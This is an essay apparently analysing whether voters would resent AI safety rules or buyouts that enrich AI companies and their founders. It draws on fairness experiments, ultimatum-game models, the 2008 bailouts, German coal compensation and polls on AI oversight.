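These stories were about small Canadian businesses 40 years ago, and everyone knew roughly what a shovel cost. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) links people's idea of a fair price to their experience of a market, and few voters know what an AI company normally earns. Kahneman and colleagues thought people judge fairness by what is normal, and that terms which seem unfair at first can become normal in time. If so, resentment of those who gain from a slowdown might fade, though perhaps not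 before the vote.

### Profit as a sign of harm

*Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) found a more general hostility to profit in seven studies. In the first two, the more profit people thought a Fortune 500 company or American industry made, the more harmful to society they thought it was, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. When the researchers described changes in a company's practices, people expected the harmful changes to increase its profit, according to NextBillion's *People Think Companies Can’t Do Good and Make Money*.

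The ratings of real companies are weak evidence that profit itself makes people suspicious, because someone who dislikes oil companies may exaggerate both their profits and the harm they do. Another of the studies avoided this problem by using imaginary organisations. People thought these organisations did more harm when the researchers labelled them "for-profit" instead of "non-profit".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that most people see profit as zero-sum, meaning that whatever a company gains, somebody else must lose. Such people would not believe that a slowdown could leave nobody worse off. If they heard that it had raised Anthropic's value, they would conclude that the public was paying for it somehow, or that the law was a sham. So a dividend would do little to win them over.

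People can also change their minds about profit. In the last three studies, which the Acton Institute cites, prompting participants to think about a company's long-run incentives weakened their anti-profit beliefs, while prompts about the short run had no effect. An AI company could similarly argue that a safety rule serves its long-run interests, since a catastrophe would ruin its business. But voters would hear this from the company that stood to gain, with Sacks and Karpf contradicting it, rather than read it in a researcher's carefully designed prompt.

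Tuck School of Business' *Loving Capitalism, Hating Profit* describes the case that got Bhattacharjee interested in the subject. Dan Pallotta ran a for-profit company that organised fundraising events for charities, and the public turned against it. One breast cancer charity dropped the company and staged its own walks, and its revenue fell by $60 million. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but people do seem able to resent a profit so much that they damage a cause they care about. The researchers worry about the same thing in politics, where, according to The Psychologist, they think anti-profit beliefs lead voters to endorse policies that do the opposite of what those voters want.

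Recent polling on AI gives some reason to doubt that this suspicion would lead the public to reject a safety rule. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of respondents thought AI companies' proposed regulations were mainly for the companies' benefit, while 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. At least 32% of respondents, or about three quarters of those who were suspicious, must therefore have held both opinions. However, the question about review did not say that any company had asked for such a rule or would profit from it.

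### Refusing money to stop an unequal split

Economists have used the ultimatum game to study the dislike of getting less than others, which they call inequity aversion. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second player. If the second player accepts, both get their shares, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, since even a dollar is better than nothing.

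In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, most participants would give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) compared results from many countries and found that 60% to 80% of offers gave the second player between 40% and 50% of the money, while only 3% gave less than a fifth. The pattern was the same in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income.

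Fehr and Schmidt explain these results with a formula. For someone who gets less than the other player, it is

U = s − α(g − s)

where s is his own gain, g is the other player's gain, and α (alpha) is how much he dislikes being behind. U is the value of the deal to him. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0, so he refuses any deal for which U is negative.

Suppose he would get $10 and the other player $30. The gap is $20, so U = 10 − 20α. If α is 0.25, the deal is worth $5 to him and he accepts. If α is 1, the deal is worth −$10 to him, and he gives up his $10 to stop the other player from getting $30. He refuses if α is above 0.5, because U is then negative.

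To match the results of real games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30%, and 4 for 10%. With those values, 40% of people would refuse the $10, and another 30% would be undecided.

Now suppose a policy gives a voter $1,000 and an AI executive $1 billion. The gap is $999,999,000, so the voter would refuse if their α were above about one millionth. The 70% of people who mind being behind at all would therefore refuse. Someone with an α of 0.5 would accept only if they got at least a third of the executive's gain, or about $333 million.

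Real people do not behave this way. They buy software and groceries from companies owned by billionaires, and most would presumably take $1,000 even if it meant a billionaire got another billion. Perhaps the dislike of being behind stops growing once the gap is huge. Fehr and Schmidt made it grow in proportion to the gap for simplicity, and admit that this may not be fully realistic. Or perhaps people do not compare themselves with billionaires.

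### Whom people compare themselves with

Players in a laboratory arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles by chance, so they naturally compare themselves with the other player and think an equal split is fair. Outside the laboratory, people seem to compare themselves mostly with others like them. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study of about 10,000 British people, who were less satisfied with their jobs if people with similar characteristics typically earned more. They also cite research in which workers at firms without unions compared their pay with that of their colleagues, not with pay at other firms. People may therefore resent a raise for someone in the same job more than billions for an AI executive such as Amodei.

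Fehr and Schmidt's formula for larger groups adds up the gaps between a person and everyone who gets more than he does, then divides the total by the number of other people in the group. The result is multiplied by α, which measures how much he dislikes getting less than others, and subtracted from his own gain. Suppose a policy gives about 340 million Americans $1,000 each and Anthropic's seven founders $1 billion each. The founders' gains come to $7 billion, or about $21 per American. A voter who compares himself with the whole country therefore has a utility of U = 1,000 − 21α, and rejects the policy only if his α is above 48. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody's α is higher than 4.

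The first two rows of the next table apply both comparisons to the earlier example of a safety policy that raises Anthropic's value by 10%. The public stake is 5% in the first row and 50% in the second.

| Gain per American | Gain per founder | Would refuse, if they compare themselves with one founder | Would refuse, if they compare themselves with all Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | $1.9 billion | 70% | 40% |
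| $257 | $1 billion | 70% | 0% |
| $1,000 | $1 billion | 70% | 0% |

These percentages come from games between two people over modest sums, so they are not forecasts. They also leave out the value of being safer, which would make people more willing to accept a policy. But they suggest that a campaign against it could do a lot of damage by changing whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt mention that people may compare themselves with someone in a prominent position. An advertisement with Amodei's face and the figure of $1.9 billion would invite that comparison, while a report on the industry's profits probably would not.

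If a policy gave the public neither money nor safety, s would be 0, and U would be negative for anyone with an α above zero, however large the group. So an executive's gain is most likely to turn people against a policy when they also think the policy is useless.

Voting also differs from the ultimatum game because one voter can hardly ever block a law. Fehr and Schmidt found that people put up with very unequal results when they could not prevent them. In experiments in four countries, nine players competed to make a deal with a tenth, and after five or six rounds the tenth player was getting all the money. Any of the nine who held out for a fair share would have lost the deal to someone else.

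A single voter is equally powerless, but he has less reason to give in. A player who refuses $10 loses that money, while a voter who is angry about Amodei's billions can vote against the law without losing anything, since his vote almost certainly won't decide the result. Resentment may therefore be more common in elections and polls than in games played for real money.

### The missing experiment on AI

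No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that an AI policy would make executives richer changes their support for it. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary who would profit from a rule. A German experiment on data centres, *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, dealt with national control, emissions and electricity prices.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is the closest experiment, registered in June with a planned sample of 1,500. A random half of the participants learn that AI may increase the returns to owning things like shares, software and data centres, and that wealthy households own most of these. They learn this after the questions on AI regulation and just before the questions on inequality and taxes on capital, so the experiment can show whether the information makes people keener to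 tax wealth, but not whether it makes them less keen on safety rules. The information is also about gains from AI in general, not gains from a policy.

Ordinary polls tend to mention a company's gain together with some harm. In the poll that Gizmodo covered, people had to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers, but they may have objected to the job losses rather than the profit.

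A survey about data centres comes closer to the ultimatum game. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked more than 3,200 Americans about having a data centre built in their area. About two thirds were opposed and fewer than a fifth were in favour. It then asked the 2,642 people who were not in favour to imagine that the company would arrange a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to say how large the rebate would have to be to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

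Like the second player in the game, these residents could turn down money and stop a company from gaining. But a data centre also brings noise and uses water, so a person who wants $1 million may be concerned about those effects rather than the company's gain. The researchers did not vary the company's profit, which would have shown whether people ask for more when the owners gain more. Richer people did want more money, with a median of $50,000 for those with household incomes above $150,000 and $10,000 for those below $75,000. The more likely reason is that $10,000 matters less to someone who already has plenty. Envy of the owners does not explain the difference, since both groups are about equally far behind a billionaire.

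Researchers also disagree about whether people's views of a data centre are about the building itself or the AI industry. In a randomized experiment, National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concluded that people judge the other three on their merits, but judge a data centre by what they think of the whole AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a survey for Harvard's Salata Institute, concluded that people weigh a data centre's local benefits and burdens as they would for any other big industrial project. Participants in research by Third Way, a think tank, believed somebody would benefit from data centres, "just not them". One complained of paying for the companies' "corporate welfare", so he was objecting to a gain at his own expense.

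A direct test could adapt the doll auction. Three groups would read about the same law slowing AI development, with the same benefits and no harm to the public. The first group would read nothing about profits. The second would read that the law would make the founders of the leading companies billions of dollars richer. The third would read that the law would raise the companies' value by just as much, but that all of the founders' gains would go to charity. If support were lower than in the first group only in the second, people would be objecting to the founders' gain itself. If it were equally lower in the second and third, they would more likely be taking the profit as a sign that something was wrong with the law.

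## What happened when governments paid unpopular companies

Governments have several times paid companies that the public blamed for serious harm, because officials thought everyone would be worse off otherwise. Two cases are most relevant to AI. During the American bank rescue of 2008 and 2009, people were both frightened and angry, as they might be about a dangerous AI company. Germany paid coal companies to close their power plants early, roughly as a government might pay an AI company to shut down.

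### The threat and the first vote

By September 2008, American banks and insurers had lost huge sums on mortgages that borrowers could not repay. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments. The government took almost 80% of AIG's stock in return. Officials feared that if more large firms failed, banks would stop lending to ordinary businesses, which would then be unable to pay their workers.

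Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary and a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage investments from financial companies. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points, or about 7%. By the statistician Nate Silver's count, 30 of the 38 members in close re-election races voted no, while the rest of the House split almost evenly.

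In a Gallup poll the next day, reprinted in PollingReport's *Business Issues in the News*, 57% of Americans wanted Congress to start over with a new plan, and 20% wanted a bill similar to the one that had just failed. Only 14% wanted no bill at all. More than half expected a depression or a severe recession if Congress did nothing.

Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October. The Treasury then changed its approach and bought shares in the banks themselves, starting with $125 billion for nine of the largest. It got back more than it had put into the banks, though this was not certain in 2008. Later in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stricter business controls sought*, 44% of Americans thought lawmakers had been right to pass the bill and 37% thought they had been wrong.

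### Two descriptions of the same rescue

Between 19 and 22 September, two pollsters asked Americans about the rescue and got opposite answers. Pew Research Center asked about the government "investing billions" to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57% called this the right thing to do. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg asked whether the government should use taxpayers' dollars to rescue private firms, or whether bailing out private companies was not its responsibility, and 31% wanted the rescue. Other polls that month used wording between these two and found support between 31% and 57%.

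| Pollster | How the question described the rescue | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Investing to keep institutions and markets secure | 57% | 30% |
| ABC News and Washington Post | Either a bailout that companies don't deserve, or necessary to protect the economy | 45% | 47% |
| CBS News and New York Times | Money to help financial institutions out of their crisis | 42% | 46% |
| Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg | Taxpayers' dollars for private firms | 31% | 55% |

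McManus (2008), in *Most Americans don't like financial bailout idea*, attributed the difference between the Pew and Los Angeles Times results to the wording of the questions. But the choice of verb probably mattered little. A week later, Pew asked half its sample about "investing" billions and the other half about "committing" them, and support was 44% and 45%, respectively.

Naming Wall Street may have mattered more than the word "bailout." HuffPost's *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* describes an experiment in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the firm SurveyUSA put different versions of the question to groups of about 500 people. Investing to keep markets secure was the most popular version. Spending billions to "rescue" Wall Street was the least popular, behind even spending billions to "bail-out" Wall Street. People seem to have disliked hearing that the money was for Wall Street,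 though the most popular version also mentioned a benefit and the others did not.

The 26-point gap between the Pew and Los Angeles Times polls is larger than the fall of 7 to 15 points that the climate research implied for AI safety rules. It probably overstates the effect of perceived enrichment, because the Los Angeles Times question also mentioned taxpayers' money and gave people a reason to say no. But opponents of an AI policy that spends public money would likewise describe it as giving taxpayers' dollars to Anthropic, while supporters would describe it as securing the country against dangerous AI.

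Many people both supported the rescue and resented it. Pew Research Center's *Small Plurality Backs Bailout Plan* (2008) found that support had fallen to 45% by 27 to 29 September, with 38% opposed, and that 61% of Americans said the plan made them angry. The most common worry was that those responsible for the crisis would be let off the hook. This greatly worried 72% of the public and 68% of the plan's supporters, so about 31% of Americans backed the plan despite that worry.

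The same figures imply that about 75% of the other respondents were very concerned about it, only seven points more than among supporters. Supporters and opponents disagreed much more about whether the government was becoming too involved in financial markets, which greatly worried 33% of supporters and 60% of opponents. Anger at the bankers was so widespread that it did little to distinguish supporters from opponents. Camille Woyak, an 82-year-old from Wisconsin whom McManus interviewed, opposed a bailout, saying "It sticks in my craw", but she remembered the Depression and thought taxpayers would have to pay.

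### The AIG bonuses and the limits on pay

People wanted the rescue to limit executives' pay. In another Gallup poll from that September, 63% called such limits very important, while 49% said the same of help for homeowners who could not pay their mortgages. The October law included weak limits. In February 2009 President Obama announced a $500,000 cap on senior executives' pay at companies that needed exceptional help, and Congress restricted bonuses at rescued companies but exempted those promised in earlier contracts.

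In March 2009, after receiving about $170 billion in federal aid, AIG paid $165 million in contractual bonuses to employees of the division whose bets had nearly destroyed the company. Morales (2009), in *Outraged Americans Want AIG Bonus Money Recovered*, reported that 59% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, were personally outraged, while 11% were not particularly bothered. 76% wanted the government to block the bonuses or get the money back.

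AIG's bonuses came to about a tenth of 1% of the government's aid to the company. Divided among 117 million American households, the bonuses came to $1.40 per household, compared with $1,450 for all the aid. The public had been almost evenly divided over the original loan, with 40% in favour and 42% opposed. After the bonuses, CBS News' *AIG Bonuses, the President and Congress* (2009) found a solid majority against any more help for the company. Some of that opposition may have come from the size of the aid, which had doubled since September 2008.

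ProPublica's *AIG's Bonus Blow-Up* pointed out that AIG had signed the bonus contracts a year earlier and journalists had written about them for months, but the public fury came when AIG paid the money. Similarly, a safety law that raised Anthropic's value might cause little resentment when it passed but a lot two years later, when a founder sold $5 billion of stock.

Within days, the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90% tax on bonuses at companies that had received large bailouts, but the Senate never took it up. In June the administration appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to set executives' pay at the seven companies that had received the most help, and in October he cut the cash salaries of their top earners by about 90% on average. The government could do this because the companies still depended on its money, and it would not have the same leverage over people who had already sold their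 shares to it.

### Germany's payments for closing coal plants

Germany decided in 2020 to stop generating electricity from coal by 2038. It promised €4.35 billion to the two main producers of power from lignite, a particularly dirty kind of coal, for closing their plants early. RWE, which operates in the west, was to get €2.6 billion, and LEAG, in the east, €1.75 billion. The law named both companies and the amount each would receive, so the sums were easy to find.

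The German government had a legal reason to pay the coal companies. They had valid permits, and the constitution protects property, so closing their plants by force could have led to years of lawsuits. The government had already faced such lawsuits over its hurried exit from nuclear power. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that energy companies were entitled to some compensation for that exit, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. The coal companies gave up their right to sue in return for their payments.

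But European Union law restricts how much governments can give to companies. The European Commission investigated the payment to RWE for more than two years before approving it in December 2023. According to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*, the Commission found that RWE was giving up profits worth measurably more than the compensation. LEAG's payment covers the costs of early closure, support for employees and forgone profits under an agreed formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*.

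On the Commission's figures, then, the payment left RWE poorer than if it had carried on operating. Critics answered that the rising price of carbon permits would soon have made many of the plants unprofitable anyway. If so, Germany paid for profits that would never have been made. An AI company's forgone profits would be far harder to estimate than a power plant's, so a similar dispute over AI would probably be worse.

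There seems to be no survey of whether Germans approved of paying RWE and LEAG. The nearest evidence is *German voters would prefer a more ambitious timeline to phase out coal* (2019), which found that voters wanted to phase out coal by 2025, and that each extra €10 a year in household costs lowered support by about seven percentage points. The compensation comes to €106 for each of 41 million households, or €7 a year over 15 years. By the paper's estimate, that would lower support by about five percentage points.

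The payments caused no uproar like the one over AIG. Climate protesters in Germany mostly wanted the mines to close sooner, and in January 2023 thousands of them tried to stop RWE from demolishing the village of Lützerath to reach the coal underneath. But the lack of an uproar over €7 a year is weak evidence of how people would react to a much larger sum.

Governments elsewhere have also paid to phase out coal. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive* (2024) puts compensation worldwide at over $200 billion. Most of it goes to governments or companies, and only a small share goes directly to workers.

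### Whether people would rather pay workers

American voters would rather compensate workers than companies. *Buy-in for Buyouts* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2023) tested support for paying a group to stop blocking a useful reform, using three surveys of 2,000 American adults each. In one, participants read that coal causes illnesses costing $309 billion a year, that lobbying had kept coal plants open, and that some people thought the only way to close them was to pay $80 billion in compensation. A random half read that the money would go to the coal industry, and the other half read that it would go to coal workers.

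Leaving out neutral answers, 61% supported the payment. On a scale from 0 to 10, support was about 0.7 points higher for paying workers than for paying the industry, which is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, about 66% supported paying workers and 56% supported paying companies. So a majority probably supported even paying companies, although participants had just read that the companies' lobbying was keeping a deadly business open.

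The researchers also asked about paying companies that sell tax software, which lobby against letting the government fill in people's tax returns. Slightly over half of participants supported this. About as many would let a foreign dictator retire safely to Switzerland in return for ending a civil war, and those people were more likely to support the payments too. This suggests that support for such payments depends partly on a general willingness to reward bad behaviour when doing so gets results.

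Opponents most often said that the recipients did not deserve the money. When a new group of participants ranked the reasons for opposing the payments, they put that objection above the worry that other industries would hold out for similar deals. One participant would have paid workers for up to a year and funded their retraining, but added that "CEO's deserve nothing".

Arel-Bundock and Pelc then asked participants to imagine that the coal companies had closed their plants in return for payments over five years, and that a new government stopped paying after two. Among those with an opinion, 43% approved of stopping the payments, compared with 50% in the tax software version. People who most wanted to phase out coal were more likely to approve.

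This study gives AI companies a reason to ask for all their money in advance, since they could not easily rebuild a research team once the staff had left. Arel-Bundock and Pelc suggest larger payments at the start to reassure the recipients. But a single payment to Anthropic would attract more attention than the same sum spread over 15 years, as in Germany.

The experiment resembles paid closure for AI more closely than the bank rescue does, but the case for paying was unusually easy to make. According to the figures participants read, the coal payment would have been worth it within four months. Nobody can give voters a similar figure for an AI catastrophe that has not happened.

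### Why taking over an AI company would pay its shareholders

If the US government took over Anthropic to stop its work, it would have to pay the company's shareholders, however reckless a court thought they had been. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which courts usually interpret as market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Congress would also have to authorise the takeover, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority.

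Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. A takeover at that price would cost about $13,200 per American household. About $1,050 of this would go to the seven founders, who would keep about $210 of that if they honoured their giving pledge.

Buying out Anthropic's shareholders at market value would in one sense not enrich them, since they would only exchange stock for cash of the same value. But the cash would be safe, while the stock could lose half its value in a bad month. Market value also includes the profits investors expect in the future, so the closer Anthropic seemed to building an AI that could do most human work, the more the public would have to pay to stop it, and the more dangerous that AI might be.

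Just compensation can also be nothing, as AIG's shareholders learned. A company led by AIG's former chief executive sued the government for taking 80% of AIG's stock. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers but awarded no money, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. (An appeals court later threw the claim out on other grounds.) A failing AI company could be cheap to take over for the same reason, but Anthropic is not failing.

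The government could avoid most of this by regulating the company instead of taking it over. During the Second World War, the government took possession of a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that it owed the owners compensation. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that their workers could do more useful jobs. The court held that the government owed nothing for those closures because it had not taken the mines for itself.

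A law that stopped Anthropic from training more powerful models, but let it keep selling its existing ones, would probably not require the government to compensate the company. A law that destroyed the whole business would be more likely to require compensation, because courts also consider how much an owner loses and what the owner could reasonably have expected. The government might still choose to pay, as Germany did, to avoid lawsuits and get the company's cooperation. Voters angry about the payment could then point out that the government had no clear legal duty to pay.

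### The backstop for OpenAI

Americans have already had a small argument about public money for an AI company. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing to buy chips. Taxpayers would then repay the lenders if OpenAI could not. Lenders would therefore charge less interest, and the saving would go to OpenAI's owners even if the company never missed a payment.

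OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while its revenue was around $20 billion a year. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks of the White House said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. It soon emerged that in late October the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit to AI data centres and to offer loans or guarantees to manufacturers of electrical equipment.

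The quick retreat suggests everybody involved expected the public to hate the idea. It doesn't show they were right. They may also have been more worried about investors, who could have taken the remark to mean OpenAI was short of money.

The debate over bailouts returned when AI shares fell in late 2026. Vanderbilt University's *After the AI Crash* (2026) had warned in March that a crash could resemble the 2008 financial crisis more than the collapse of internet companies in 2000, because the economy relied so heavily on AI investment and much of the financing was opaque. According to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026), watchdog groups urged lawmakers in November to rule out a bailout in advance. On the right, Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) objected that government stakes in AI companies would concentrate even more power in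 Washington. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun through tax credits, direct investment and help with sales abroad.

No published poll seems to ask directly about rescuing an AI company. The closest is Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025), a YouGov survey of 1,016 voters that December. In it, 85% supported a law to make "Big Tech, not taxpayers" pay the true cost of data centres, and 14% opposed it. But voters were first told that data centres raised energy bills, caused pollution, used billions in public money and created few jobs, so a large majority was almost guaranteed. The question also left out how the companies' failure would affect the economy, which was the main argument for rescuing the banks.

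### Which payments people accepted

The size of a payment does not explain how people reacted to it. The next table compares the sums, without adjusting for inflation.

| Payment | Total | Per household | What polls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG bonuses | $165 million | $1.40 | 76% wanted them blocked or recovered |
| First loan to AIG | $85 billion | $730 | 40% in favour, 42% opposed |
| Bank rescue, as Congress authorised it | $700 billion | $6,000 | 44% called it right, 37% wrong |
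| German coal compensation | €4.35 billion | €106 | no direct question |
| Buying Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $13,200 | no direct question |

People hated the bonuses most, even though they were the smallest payment. The bonuses protected nobody and went to the individuals people blamed. People could understand the purpose of the bank rescue, and many expected to lose their jobs or savings without it.

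Americans also cared about what they would get. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, taken the day the House rejected the first bill, 61% of voters thought the plan did too little to help ordinary Americans, while 34% thought it did too much to help financial institutions. The poll sampled only 424 voters, but the difference is large. This fits the view that people object less to a company's gain when they get a share.

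The rescue of the car industry is another example. In September 2008 only 25% of Americans favoured loans to ailing carmakers. In a later poll on PollingReport, 53% said the government had been right to help, and 50% called the rescue a success. By then General Motors had recovered and its workers had kept their jobs, but its chief executive had been forced out and its old shareholders had lost almost everything. These harsh terms may not be what changed people's minds, because the poll questions differed and people tend to view a rescue more favourably once it has worked.

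Buying Anthropic to close it would be hard to arrange on such terms. The government could punish General Motors' shareholders because the company was bankrupt, but it would have to pay Anthropic's shareholders the full market price, including about $140 billion to the founders. Anthropic's employees would lose their jobs, and the government would have no recovered company to sell afterwards. The public would get only safety from a disaster that most people had never seen. In September 2008, the House rejected the first bank bailout bill even though Lehman had already gone bankrupt.

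## Whether it matters who proposes a rule and who enforces it

Henry Paulson had once run one of the banks he asked Congress to rescue in 2008. Amodei is in a more awkward position, because he is asking for AI rules while still running an AI company. A voter could object to that as procedurally unfair, even if nobody made any money from the rules.

It may be easier to make the process fairer than to divide the gains more fairly. Congress would struggle to stop Anthropic's shares from rising under a law that held back its rivals, but it can choose who writes the law and who checks that companies obey it.

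### What a company's endorsement does to a rule

A company's endorsement might raise or lower public support for a rule. If an oil company asks for a tax on oil, people may think the case for the tax must be very strong, since the company is arguing against its own interest. If a company asks for a rule that would hurt its competitors, people may take the request as a warning.

The sensible reaction depends on what kinds of rules the company would support. Suppose a voter thinks a proposed rule has a 50% chance of making AI safer, and then hears that Anthropic supports it. The table shows what her new estimate should be under three beliefs about the company, using Bayes' theorem. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

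| What she believes about the company | Chance it would endorse a rule that works | Chance it would endorse a useless rule | Her new estimate that the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would lose money from the rule | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| It would profit whether or not the rule worked | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| It would profit most if the rule were useless | 20% | 80% | 20% |

A person who thinks Anthropic would profit whether or not a rule works learns nothing from the company's support for it. That support is a warning only to people who think the company prefers rules that don't work. Karpf, who expects Anthropic to revise inconvenient proposals, is close to that position. Amodei's defenders would say that he is arguing against his own interest, and would point to Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model.

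No experiment seems to have varied whether an AI company endorses a rule. In other fields, the endorser has often mattered less than either prediction implies. In two survey experiments, one on a planned EU-US trade agreement and one on the Paris climate agreement, interest groups' arguments changed people's opinions, especially if they knew little about the policy. Knowing which group had made an argument had little effect, even on people who trusted that group. Researchers who tested lobbying campaigns also found that the type of coalition behind a campaign made no difference.

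Political parties seem to have more influence. In *What Shapes Public Support for Climate Change Mitigation Policies?*, Rinscheid, Pianta and Weber (2020) showed 1,520 Americans pairs of proposals for phasing out petrol cars or for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. Each proposal had a randomly chosen endorser, either one of the two main parties or another important player in the debate. When a party endorsed a proposal, people's acceptance depended on how much they trusted that party. This fits the poll on public ownership of AI companies, where naming Bernie Sanders lowered support among Republicans. An endorsement from Trump would probably move more voters than one from Amodei.

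That is only mildly reassuring for Amodei, because his critics also have an argument, and arguments do change opinions. A survey experiment on climate regulation tested a similar argument, that large companies adjust to new rules easily while small ones struggle. Among people who read it, those who disliked large corporations were more opposed to climate action. This is some of the best evidence for the pessimistic view, since most people dislike the AI giants too. However, the argument presumably appealed to people partly because they sympathized with small businesses. Anthropic's struggling rivals include companies worth billions of dollars, which are harder to sympathize with.

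A company can also weaken support for regulation by behaving well before anyone forces it to. In experiments with members of the Audubon Society, a large American environmental organisation, companies' voluntary environmental measures could dissuade members from calling for stricter laws. If voters react the same way to Anthropic's voluntary evaluators, the danger is that they will decide they no longer need a law, not that they will reject one because Anthropic wants it.

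People do not seem to insist that the government write the rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, government authorship added only about three points, and even proposals developed by technology firms got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People preferred the government to write the rules for AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference for AI at work. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs objected most to firms writing the rules.

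### Whom Americans would trust to oversee AI

Most Americans think someone should oversee advanced AI, but they disagree about who. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. 48% chose 10, and 78% chose 6 or more.

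They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, and no oversight. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked one of the listed options, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but someone who trusted nobody on the list would also choose it. An undecided person might accept any competent agency, while a person who distrusts everyone on the list will have a reason to object to whichever one Congress picks.

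People who cared most about monitoring were the least keen on private firms. The study estimates that someone who rated monitoring 10 had about 4.6 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over private firms as a similar person who rated it 5, and about 2.8 times the odds of choosing the US government over private firms. So the people most likely to support a safety rule are also the most likely to object if the industry runs it. Worry about Chinese leadership in AI instead made people more likely to choose either the US government or private firms.

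One weakness of the question is that operating a system is different from inspecting it. Someone can trust an airline to fly planes and still want the government to check the engines.

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports the August 2026 survey that asked specifically about monitoring, in which no answer came near a majority. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration came first with 23%, but it was competing with three bodies made up of people from the industry:

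- a coalition of AI technology leaders (18%)
- an international board of industry experts (13%)
- an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress (11%)

Together these options got 42%, nearly twice the agency's share. Among people who use AI every day, 29% chose the coalition and 18% chose the association under Congress.

This looks inconsistent with the polls in which large majorities preferred government standards to company standards. Many people probably want the government to have the final say but doubt that officials understand AI well enough to do the work. That would also explain why partnerships did well in the RAND survey. These people would be hard to satisfy with an inspector who had never worked in the industry, but hiring someone with that experience would not satisfy their critics.

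### The same decision under two presidents

Even an expert government agency has a political problem, because it answers to a president whom about half the country did not vote for. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, measured how much this matters. Under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended letting farmers spray citrus trees with antibiotics to fight a disease. It used the same scientific evidence both times, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the decision to either administration.

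They recruited 5,566 Democrats. Some read that the EPA under Trump had found that the spraying posed little risk, and others read the same about the EPA under Biden. Both groups saw the opponents' warnings, the same list of the agency's scientific arguments, and a photograph of the relevant president.

In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted the spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1% in the Trump group. The Trump group also trusted the agency's scientific evaluation less, although both groups had read the same science. Participants then divided a dollar between themselves and an organisation that campaigns against the spraying. The Trump group gave the organisation 39.4 cents on average, and the Biden group gave 34.3. The results were the same whether the text named the EPA or referred only to "the relevant regulatory agency", so the effect was not due to the EPA's own reputation.

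A drop of 7.5 points is about as large as the smaller of the two losses that the climate research implied for an AI rule that enriches executives. But the decision here gave an industry permission, and distrust made people want to withdraw it. The equivalent for AI is an agency that declares a new model safe. If Trump's officials approved a model from Anthropic, Democrats would probably doubt them more than they would doubt Biden's officials. They might want stricter limits on the model, but they would not necessarily oppose the law that required the approval.

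The sample included no Republicans, so the experiment cannot show whether they would react the same way to a Democratic president. If they did, a change of president might leave total support for an agency's decisions about the same while changing which party's supporters trusted them.

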